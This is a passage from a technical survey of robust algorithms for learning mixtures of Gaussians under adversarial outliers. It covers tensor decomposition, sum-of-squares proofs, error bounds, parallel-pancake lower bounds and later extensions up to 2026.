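Σᵢ wᵢ(xᵀSᵢy)Sᵢ + Σᵢ wᵢ[(Sᵢx)(Sᵢy)ᵀ + (Sᵢy)(Sᵢx)ᵀ].

The first sum is a combination of the unknown matrices, and the second has rank at most 2k. The algorithm adds 4k such collapses, each multiplied by a random coefficient. Some choice of coefficients makes the first sum almost exactly equal to one chosen Sᵢ, even if some of the Sᵢ coincide or are combinations of the others.

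The right coefficients depend on the unknown Sᵢ, so the algorithm tries many random choices. Each try has a small chance of success that does not depend on d, so a number of tries independent of d yields a good matrix for every component. When k = 3 and the means are 0, there are 12 collapses, so each good matrix differs from its Sᵢ by an error of rank at most 72, plus a small Frobenius error. If the means are nonzero, there are a few more low-rank terms.

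### Searching for the missing part

The low-rank error may be large, and the fourth-order tensor alone cannot always remove it, because some mixtures match a Gaussian's low-order moments in a hidden direction. The algorithm uses the higher-order tensors to find a low-dimensional subspace that nearly contains the error.

The algorithm flattens each tensor into a matrix with d rows and keeps the directions with large singular values, which measure how strongly a direction contributes to the tensor. Along any direction u perpendicular to all of these, the mixture's moments must nearly match those of a standard Gaussian. An extension of a result by Moitra and Valiant shows that if the first 2k moments of a one-dimensional mixture match closely enough, every component is close to a standard Gaussian. So the means and the Sᵢ have almost no effect in direction u. The algorithm then adds the large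 singular directions of the candidate matrix, which gives a subspace that nearly contains both the means and the missing correction to the covariance.

The dimension of this subspace does not grow with d. The squares of a matrix's singular values add up to its squared Frobenius norm, which here has a bound independent of d. For example, if the squared norm is 5, at most 500 singular values can be 0.1 or larger.

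The basic algorithm searches the subspace with a fine grid. It tries every grid point as a mean and every combination of O(k²) rank-1 matrices as the correction. In the example with diag(1, 1, −1), rescaling the collapsed matrix by 3 gives diag(3, 1, −1), and subtracting 2 from the first entry corrects it. The full search tries the same kind of correction in more dimensions. The length of the resulting list is exponential in a power of 1/ε but independent of d.

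A tournament from Kane's paper uses fresh data to choose among the resulting mixtures. For each pair of candidates, it takes the region where the first has the higher density. It accepts a candidate whose probabilities for all these regions match the observed frequencies to within 4ε. If some candidate is within distance ε of the truth, the accepted one is within 8ε. If the best candidate's error is larger than ε, the accepted one's error is at most eight times that error.

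### Components with very small weights

This procedure becomes too slow when w_min is small. Components of weight below ε can count as outliers, but w_min can still be as small as ε. The sum-of-squares proof of anti-concentration, which limits how many points lie in a narrow band, has a degree that grows polynomially with 1/w_min. The degree appears in the exponent of the running time, so the power of d would depend on ε.

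Bakshi and colleagues observed that the clustering proof needs anti-concentration only for pairs of components with very different variances along some direction. They therefore dropped anti-concentration and split the data only when two covariances differ greatly in Frobenius distance, measured relative to the covariance of the whole mixture. The degree of the new proof does not depend on w_min. The full algorithm rescales the data before splitting it.

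The drawback is that the remaining parts may contain thin components, which have almost no variance in some direction. For these, a small Frobenius error can mean a large error in total variation distance. If the true variance is 0.0001 and the estimate is 0.01, the difference is less than 0.01, but the total variation distance between the two bell curves is 0.80.

However, a thin component is easy to split off once the algorithm has found its thin direction. The rescaled mixture has variance about 1 in every direction, so along the thin direction either some component is much wider or the means are spread out. For example, if two equally likely components have mean 0 and variances 0.0001 and 2, nearly all of the thin component's points lie within 0.05 of 0, but only about 3% of the wide one's do. If all components are thin along that direction, there must be a gap between their means, and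 the algorithm splits the mixture there.

The algorithm can split the sample along a thin direction only after the tensor decomposition, because it uses the resulting covariance estimates to find that direction. It then starts again on each part, which contains fewer components. If no estimated component is thin, it keeps the estimates as a candidate mixture.

Small weights are also a problem for the tensor decomposition, which needs the outlier fraction to be much smaller than every remaining weight. The algorithm therefore treats components with weights below a cutoff as outliers, and raises the cutoff each time it discards one. If the cutoff were fixed, discarding a component just below it could make the outlier fraction almost as large as the weight of a component just above it.

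As a simplified example, suppose the cutoff is the fourth root of the outlier fraction, which starts at 10⁻¹⁶, and the components have weights of 0.00005, 0.2 and about 0.8. The first cutoff is 0.0001, so the lightest component is now counted as outliers. The outlier fraction is then at most about 0.0001, which raises the cutoff to 0.1. Both remaining weights exceed this cutoff and are at least 2,000 times the outlier fraction. The actual cutoffs use much smaller powers of ε that depend on the number of remaining components.

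The weights are unknown, so the algorithm guesses whether to discard a component, just as it guesses whether to cluster or decompose. It repeats the whole procedure with new guesses, and the tournament selects among the results.

### Reducing the error to a power of ε

With these changes, the basic algorithm achieves an error of ε^(c_k), and the power of d in its running time no longer depends on ε. But it needs about exp(O(k)/ε²) repetitions, which is exponential in 1/ε. To make the running time polynomial, the first version runs the algorithm as if the outlier fraction were ε′ = 1/√(log(1/ε)), which is valid because an algorithm that tolerates more outliers also tolerates fewer. The number of repetitions drops to exp(O(k)·log(1/ε)), a power of 1/ε, but the error is now a power of ε′, which is much larger than ε (about 0.27 when ε = 10⁻⁶). This substitution produces the logarithm in the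 first theorem.

Two changes make it unnecessary. The first is to the clustering step, which produces more than 1/w_min small candidate clusters and then guesses which side of the split each belongs to. With 100 clusters, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible guesses. The improved version robustly estimates each candidate cluster's covariance and merges clusters with similar covariances. This leaves at most k groups, so for k = 3 there are at most 8 ways to assign them to two sides.

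The second change replaces the grid search in the small subspace with Moitra and Valiant's 2010 algorithm, which cannot handle outliers. Bakshi and colleagues choose the parameters so that the subspace is small enough, and the required accuracy modest enough, for about 1/ε points to suffice. A random sample of that size has a good chance of containing no outliers. With ε = 1%, the chance that 100 points are all clean is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Their algorithm can therefore try several samples and add each result to the list of candidates.

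Moitra and Valiant's algorithm also requires the components to be a minimum distance apart, but components in the subspace may nearly coincide. If two are close enough, a sample of this size is not enough to distinguish them from a single Gaussian, so the proof can treat them as one.

### From a close mixture to close components

Parameter recovery needs no further change to the algorithm. It follows from a theorem that if any two mixtures of at most k Gaussians are close in total variation distance, then each component of non-negligible weight in one is close to some component in the other.

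Liu and Moitra had proved a version of this under extra conditions on the weights, variances and distances between components. Bakshi and colleagues reduce the general case to one that Liu and Moitra's argument covers. They first treat very light components as noise, using a cutoff well below the remaining weights. They then pool the components of both mixtures and divide them into clusters so that no two components in the same cluster are nearly disjoint. Finally, they adjust the parameters slightly until any two components in a cluster are either identical or clearly different.

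## How good the guarantees are: error, assumptions and running time

The theorem behind parameter recovery builds on work by Liu and Moitra. In 2020, independently of Bakshi and colleagues, they found another algorithm for robustly learning overlapping Gaussians. Their first result recovered more about each mixture, and more accurately, but it applied to fewer mixtures.

### Liu and Moitra's proof

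Both algorithms split the data into parts whose components are not too far apart, rescale each part and estimate its Hermite tensors. Bakshi and colleagues then decompose a tensor. Liu and Moitra instead guess the weights of a candidate mixture, treat its means and covariances as unknowns, and require its Hermite tensors to match the estimates. They pass these equations to the sum-of-squares method.

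Their proof packs all the Hermite moments into one function. In one dimension, let component i have mean μᵢ and variance 1 + sᵢ, and let hₘ be the mixture's average of the m-th Hermite polynomial. Then

h₀ + h₁y + h₂y²/2! + h₃y³/3! + … = Σᵢ wᵢ·exp(μᵢy + sᵢy²/2).

The right-hand side has one exponential per component. Differentiating with respect to y and then subtracting (μᵢ + sᵢy) times the original function deletes the i-th exponential.

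Suppose the true mixture has two components, both with mean 0, and with variances 1 + s₁ and 1 + s₂. The operation that deletes the first component's exponential multiplies the second's by (s₂ − s₁)y. Because of the extra factor y, deleting the second exponential then takes two operations instead of one. Applying the same three operations to a candidate component with mean 0 and variance 1 + s leaves its exponential multiplied by a polynomial in y with leading coefficient (s − s₁)(s − s₂)².

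The full proof applies such operations to the difference between the candidate mixture's function and the true one, and also deletes the candidate's other components. If the Hermite moments nearly match, the difference has small coefficients, so the product that remains is small too. At least one of its factors is therefore small, so the candidate component is close to a true component or to another candidate component. Further identities of this kind complete the argument. In d dimensions, the μᵢ and sᵢ become polynomials in auxiliary variables, and the bounds still don't depend on d. Since each step is a polynomial identity, the argument is also a sum-of-squares proof, which the algorithm requires.

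### Assumptions and priority

Liu and Moitra's original theorem recovers every component and weight to within a fixed power of ε. It has three conditions:

- The weights are fractions with bounded denominators.
- Every pair of components has total variation distance above a constant, however small ε is.
- The variance in every direction lies between a power of ε/d and a power of d/ε.

The first theorem of Bakshi and colleagues requires none of these conditions, but it guarantees only a good overall fit, with an error that shrinks like a power of 1/log(1/ε).

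Each team then used the other's work. Liu and Moitra dropped the condition on denominators by using the clustering argument that Bakshi and colleagues had repaired. They also lowered the required distance between components to a power of ε with an argument of their own. They still need a lower bound on the weights and the limits on the variances. Bakshi and colleagues used Liu and Moitra's identifiability result to improve their own error to a power of ε and add parameter recovery.

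The two groups describe each other's work as independent and concurrent. Liu and Moitra claim the first provably robust algorithm for any constant number of Gaussians, under mild assumptions. Bakshi and colleagues claim the first polynomial-time algorithm for arbitrary mixtures, and add that none existed before, even for two components. These claims are compatible because they concern different theorems.

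The teams disagree about how much the assumptions matter. Bakshi and colleagues say that removing each assumption takes significant new ideas. Liu and Moitra reply that the conditions come from the clustering step, which is separate from their main contribution, and that they could remove the one on denominators "straightforwardly". They also point out that every robust parameter recovery algorithm known in 2021 relied on Liu and Moitra's identifiability proof. The later versions give both sides some support. Liu and Moitra kept their core argument unchanged but took the better clustering from the other team, and only Bakshi and colleagues allow components with zero variance in some directions.

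### How small the error can be

The exponents in these error bounds depend on k and can be tiny. In the first theorem of Bakshi and colleagues, the exponent of the logarithm is k^(−O(k²)). With the hidden constant set to 1, this is 1/19,683 for three components. The table below uses a much more generous exponent, 0.1, for both of their bounds. The last column shows an error of ε·log(1/ε) for comparison.

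| ε | 1/(log(1/ε))^0.1 | ε^0.1 | ε·log(1/ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.046 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.77 | 0.25 | 0.000014 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.0000000023 |

Total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the first two bounds guarantee little at ε = 1%. For the first bound to fall to 0.1, ε would have to be e^(−10,000,000,000). These are worst-case bounds, so the actual error may be smaller.

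Some loss of this kind is unavoidable for any algorithm that has to recover the components. Consider two mixtures of bell curves with variance 1. The first has centres at −0.3 and 0.3 with equal weights. The second has centres at −0.15 and 0.6 with weights 0.8 and 0.2. Both have mean 0 and variance 1.09, and their total variation distance is only about 0.005. An adversary who controls 1% of the data can make the first look exactly like the second, so no algorithm can tell whether the weights are 0.5 and 0.5 or 0.8 and 0.2.

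Moving all the centres ten times closer to 0 shrinks the gaps between components tenfold but the distance between the two mixtures about a thousandfold, because the mixtures have the same first two moments. With more components, two mixtures can match in more moments, and the adversary can hide larger gaps. Liu and Moitra (2021) conclude in *Learning GMMs with Nearly Optimal Robustness Guarantees* that no algorithm can recover the components of every mixture of k Gaussians more accurately than ε^(O(1/k)). If the exponent were exactly 1/k, an outlier fraction ε of 1% would mean an error of 0.1 for two components and 0.32 for four.

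This limit does not apply to the overall fit, because two mixtures that the adversary can make look alike are nearly the same distribution, so either is a good estimate of the other. Bakshi and colleagues call their error, a power of ε, close to the best possible for proper learning. This is true for the components, but a brute-force search with unlimited time could achieve an overall error of order ε.

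Liu and Moitra's 2021 algorithm achieves Õ(ε) for the overall distribution in polynomial time. They show that, for suitable mixtures, the total variation distance equals the total difference in a fixed, finite list of Hermite moments, up to logarithmic factors. The deletion operation explains why a finite list is enough. For a single Gaussian in one dimension, it yields

hₘ₊₁ = μhₘ + m·s·hₘ₋₁,

so each moment follows from the two before it. Mixtures obey a longer rule of the same kind. Two mixtures that nearly agree in enough early moments therefore nearly agree in the later ones too.

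The algorithm still has to find a distribution with the measured moments. For Gaussian mixtures, this means solving a system of polynomial equations with many disconnected solutions. Liu and Moitra avoid this by allowing a larger class of outputs, with densities of the form

Q₁(x)G₁(x) + … + Qₖ(x)Gₖ(x),

where each Gᵢ is a Gaussian density and each Qᵢ is a polynomial that is never negative. A user can draw samples from such a distribution and compute probabilities with it, but it is not a Gaussian mixture and does not reveal the k groups. The theorem also needs weights above a constant, and variances that are neither larger than a power of log(1/ε) nor smaller than its inverse.

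Avoiding the logarithmic factors may require more than polynomial time. Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2017), in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians*, proved that a broad class of polynomial-time algorithms cannot achieve an error substantially below ε√(log(1/ε)), even for a single Gaussian with covariance I. Their proof requires an adversary who can remove good data as well as add bad data. If the adversary can only add outliers, a polynomial-time algorithm achieves an error of O(ε).

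### Parallel pancakes

The 2017 paper also helps explain why the running time grows so quickly with k. Bakshi and colleagues need d^(O(k)) samples. At d = 100, d^k is a million for k = 3 and ten billion for k = 5, and the constant in the exponent may make the actual number much larger. This still improves on Moitra and Valiant's 2010 algorithm for clean data, whose exponent is k^(Ω(k)), where Ω(k) means at least proportional to k.

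Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart's lower bound applies to statistical query algorithms, which never see individual data points. The algorithm chooses a function with values between −1 and 1 and receives its average over the distribution, with an error of at most τ. Averaging the function over about 1/τ² samples is equally accurate, so a small τ corresponds to a large sample. Many standard techniques work this way, including spectral methods, moment and tensor methods, and expectation–maximization, a common way to fit mixtures. To learn every mixture of k Gaussians, even roughly, a statistical query algorithm needs either a number of queries exponential in a power of d or a query with τ as small as d^(−Ω(k)).

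The proof uses mixtures that look Gaussian in all but one hidden direction v. For k = 3, an example can be built from three points on a line: 0 with weight 2/3, and √3 and −√3 with weight 1/6 each. This distribution has the same first five moments as a standard Gaussian, but its sixth moment is 9 instead of 15. Replacing each point with a narrow Gaussian and moving the outer two slightly inward keeps the first five moments the same. The full mixture follows this one-dimensional distribution along v and is standard Gaussian in all perpendicular directions. Each component is thin along v and wide in every other direction, so the mixture resembles a set of parallel pancakes.

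Along v, the data form three separate spikes. Finding v is hard because the moment tensors up to order five are exactly those of a standard Gaussian. Along a direction whose angle with v has cosine t, the gap of 6 in the sixth moment shrinks to 6t⁶. For a typical random direction in 100 dimensions, t is about 0.1 in absolute value, so the gap is about 0.000006. With k pancakes, the first 2k − 1 moments match and the gap in the next one shrinks like t^(2k).

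Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart show that about k·log d samples are enough to learn such a mixture by exhaustive search, but the search takes exponential time. Their lower bound rules out statistical query algorithms that learn all mixtures with an exponent of d that doesn't depend on k, even if the components barely overlap and there are no outliers. Bakshi and colleagues cite this bound as evidence that their own d^(O(k)) has the right form.

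The bound does not rule out a faster algorithm of another type, but later work made one less likely. Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues (2025) recount this work in *On Learning Parallel Pancakes with Mostly Uniform Weights*. Other researchers proved similar hardness for all efficient algorithms under cryptographic assumptions, and Diakonikolas and another group of coauthors proved a similar result for sum-of-squares algorithms. The bound also doesn't show that every mixture is this hard. It doesn't cover spherical components, for example, because a pancake-shaped component is far from spherical.

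### Mixtures that escape the bound

The hard examples are unusual in that some of their weights are exponentially small and their components have different means. With ten pancakes, the construction above gives each outermost component a weight of about 0.0004%.

Anderson, Bafna and colleagues (2024), in *Dimension Reduction via Sum-of-Squares and Improved Clustering Algorithms for Non-Spherical Mixtures*, found faster algorithms for well-separated mixtures without these peculiarities. If all means are 0, their algorithm clusters the data in time d^(O(1)) multiplied by a function of the smallest weight, w_min, so the exponent of d no longer depends on k. The algorithm tolerates outliers as long as ε is much smaller than w_min.

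Anderson and colleagues' main tool is a projection to a space whose dimension does not depend on d and in which at least one pair of components stays separated. Such a projection is easy to find for spherical components, because one can compute the space containing the means from the covariance of the data. For general covariances, the natural substitute for the data's covariance is the fourth-order tensor, but its symmetrization can hide the relevant directions. They therefore use sum-of-squares to identify the directions in which all components have about the same variance, then look for a direction that is not among them.

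The paper's bound on the factor that depends on w_min is a triple exponential in roughly 1/w_min². For two components of equal weight, ignoring logarithmic factors, this is e^(e^(e^4)), a number with more than 10²³ digits. The paper improves how the running time grows with d, but its bound is too large to be practical for any realistic problem.

Anderson and colleagues also study components that share one unknown covariance, as the pancakes do. For these mixtures they need d^(O(log(1/w_min))) samples, again with a factor depending on w_min, so pancakes with equal weights are much easier to learn than the hardest ones. The 2025 paper by Diakonikolas and colleagues shows that statistical query algorithms still need a complexity of d^(Ω(log k)), even with equal weights and no outliers.

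The logarithm appears because equal weights limit how many moments can match. For k equally likely points and any nonnegative function f, the average of f² is at most k times the squared average of f. For a standard Gaussian, the average of x⁸ is 105 and the average of x⁴ is 3, so with f(x) = x⁴, k must be at least 105/9, or about 11.7. Matching the first eight moments therefore takes at least 12 equally weighted points, whereas five points with freely chosen weights can match the first nine. Diakonikolas and colleagues also give an algorithm for the case where only a few weights are arbitrary and the rest are equal. It distinguishes pancakes from a standard Gaussian, but it does not learn the mixture, and it assumes clean data.

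Other work extends the sum-of-squares approach to components that are not Gaussian. Earlier certificates of anti-concentration relied on rotational symmetry, which reduces the question to one dimension. Bakshi, Kothari and colleagues (2024) removed this requirement in *Efficient Certificates of Anti-Concentration Beyond Gaussians*. They show that a sum-of-squares relaxation can directly bound the largest share of the points that lies in a narrow band in any direction. The resulting clustering algorithm handles stretched and shifted copies of the uniform distribution on a cube, among others. Its running time is quasi-polynomial, with an exponent that grows like a power of log d. The main theorem assumes clean data, but they remark that standard techniques extend it to strong contamination.

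*On the SoS Certifiability of Log-Concave Distributions* (2026) adds sum-of-squares certificates for another broad class, log-concave distributions, which include Gaussian and Laplace distributions. After completing the original proof, the author found that the AI model GPT-6 Pro could produce a similar one from a single prompt, and used the model's suggestion to simplify the argument.

Kalavasis, Kothari and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Mixture Models via Efficient High-dimensional Sparse Fourier Transforms*, do not use moments. If all components are shifted copies of one known distribution, the Fourier transform of the mixture is the transform of that distribution times a sum of k pure waves, one for each centre. Dividing by the known transform isolates the waves. For Laplace components, this gives an algorithm polynomial in d and k that needs no minimum separation between centres. The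 method fails for Gaussians because their transform decays too fast. At frequency 5, with variance 1, the division multiplies any measurement error by about 270,000 for a Gaussian, compared with 13.5 for a Laplace distribution. The mixture algorithm assumes clean data. A separate result on estimating a single mean allows outliers, but only from an adversary who cannot see the noise in the data.

Carpentier and Verzelen (2026), in *The low-degree sample complexity of clustering Gaussian mixtures*, study spherical Gaussians with more groups than dimensions, also without outliers. They determine how much data an algorithm needs if it can only evaluate low-degree polynomials of the data. With 100 dimensions, about 316 randomly placed groups and a modest separation, their formula gives roughly 100 million points, up to slowly growing factors. With unlimited computing time, about 5,500 points would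 be enough. Many researchers had conjectured that, for a wide range of problems, every polynomial-time algorithm fails where low-degree polynomials fail. Carpentier and Verzelen report that recent work disproved the standard form of this conjecture, but they still regard the failure of low-degree polynomials as convincing evidence that a problem is computationally hard. Lower bounds for statistical query algorithms also cover only a restricted class of methods.

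### Use in practice

The two main papers on robustly learning general mixtures prove that polynomial-time algorithms exist, but these algorithms are impractical because they rely on semidefinite programs and many guesses. Simpler robust estimators do scale to real data, though they estimate quantities such as a single mean or covariance, not the components of a general mixture. Bakshi and colleagues name as examples the estimators developed in 2016 and 2017 by Diakonikolas and coauthors and by Lai and colleagues, and mention applications in exploratory data analysis and in defending machine learning systems against manipulated data.

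Zhang and Singer (2026), in *Robust Moment-Based Estimation via Spectral Gradient Reweighting*, offer a more practical method for some mixtures under strong contamination. The method applies to Gaussians with low-rank covariances, observed with added Gaussian noise. It adjusts the parameters step by step until the mixture's moments match those of the data. If a small set of data points pulls the parameters unusually hard in the same direction at any step, the algorithm reduces their weight, much as the 2016 filter removes points that inflate the variance.

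In Zhang and Singer's experiments, this method was substantially more accurate than moment matching that has no protection against outliers. Their code is public. The method's guarantee is weaker than those of the theoretical algorithms because it holds only near the true parameters. The error bound contains √(ε/(1 − 2ε)), about 0.10 at ε = 1%, multiplied by factors that depend on the mixture.
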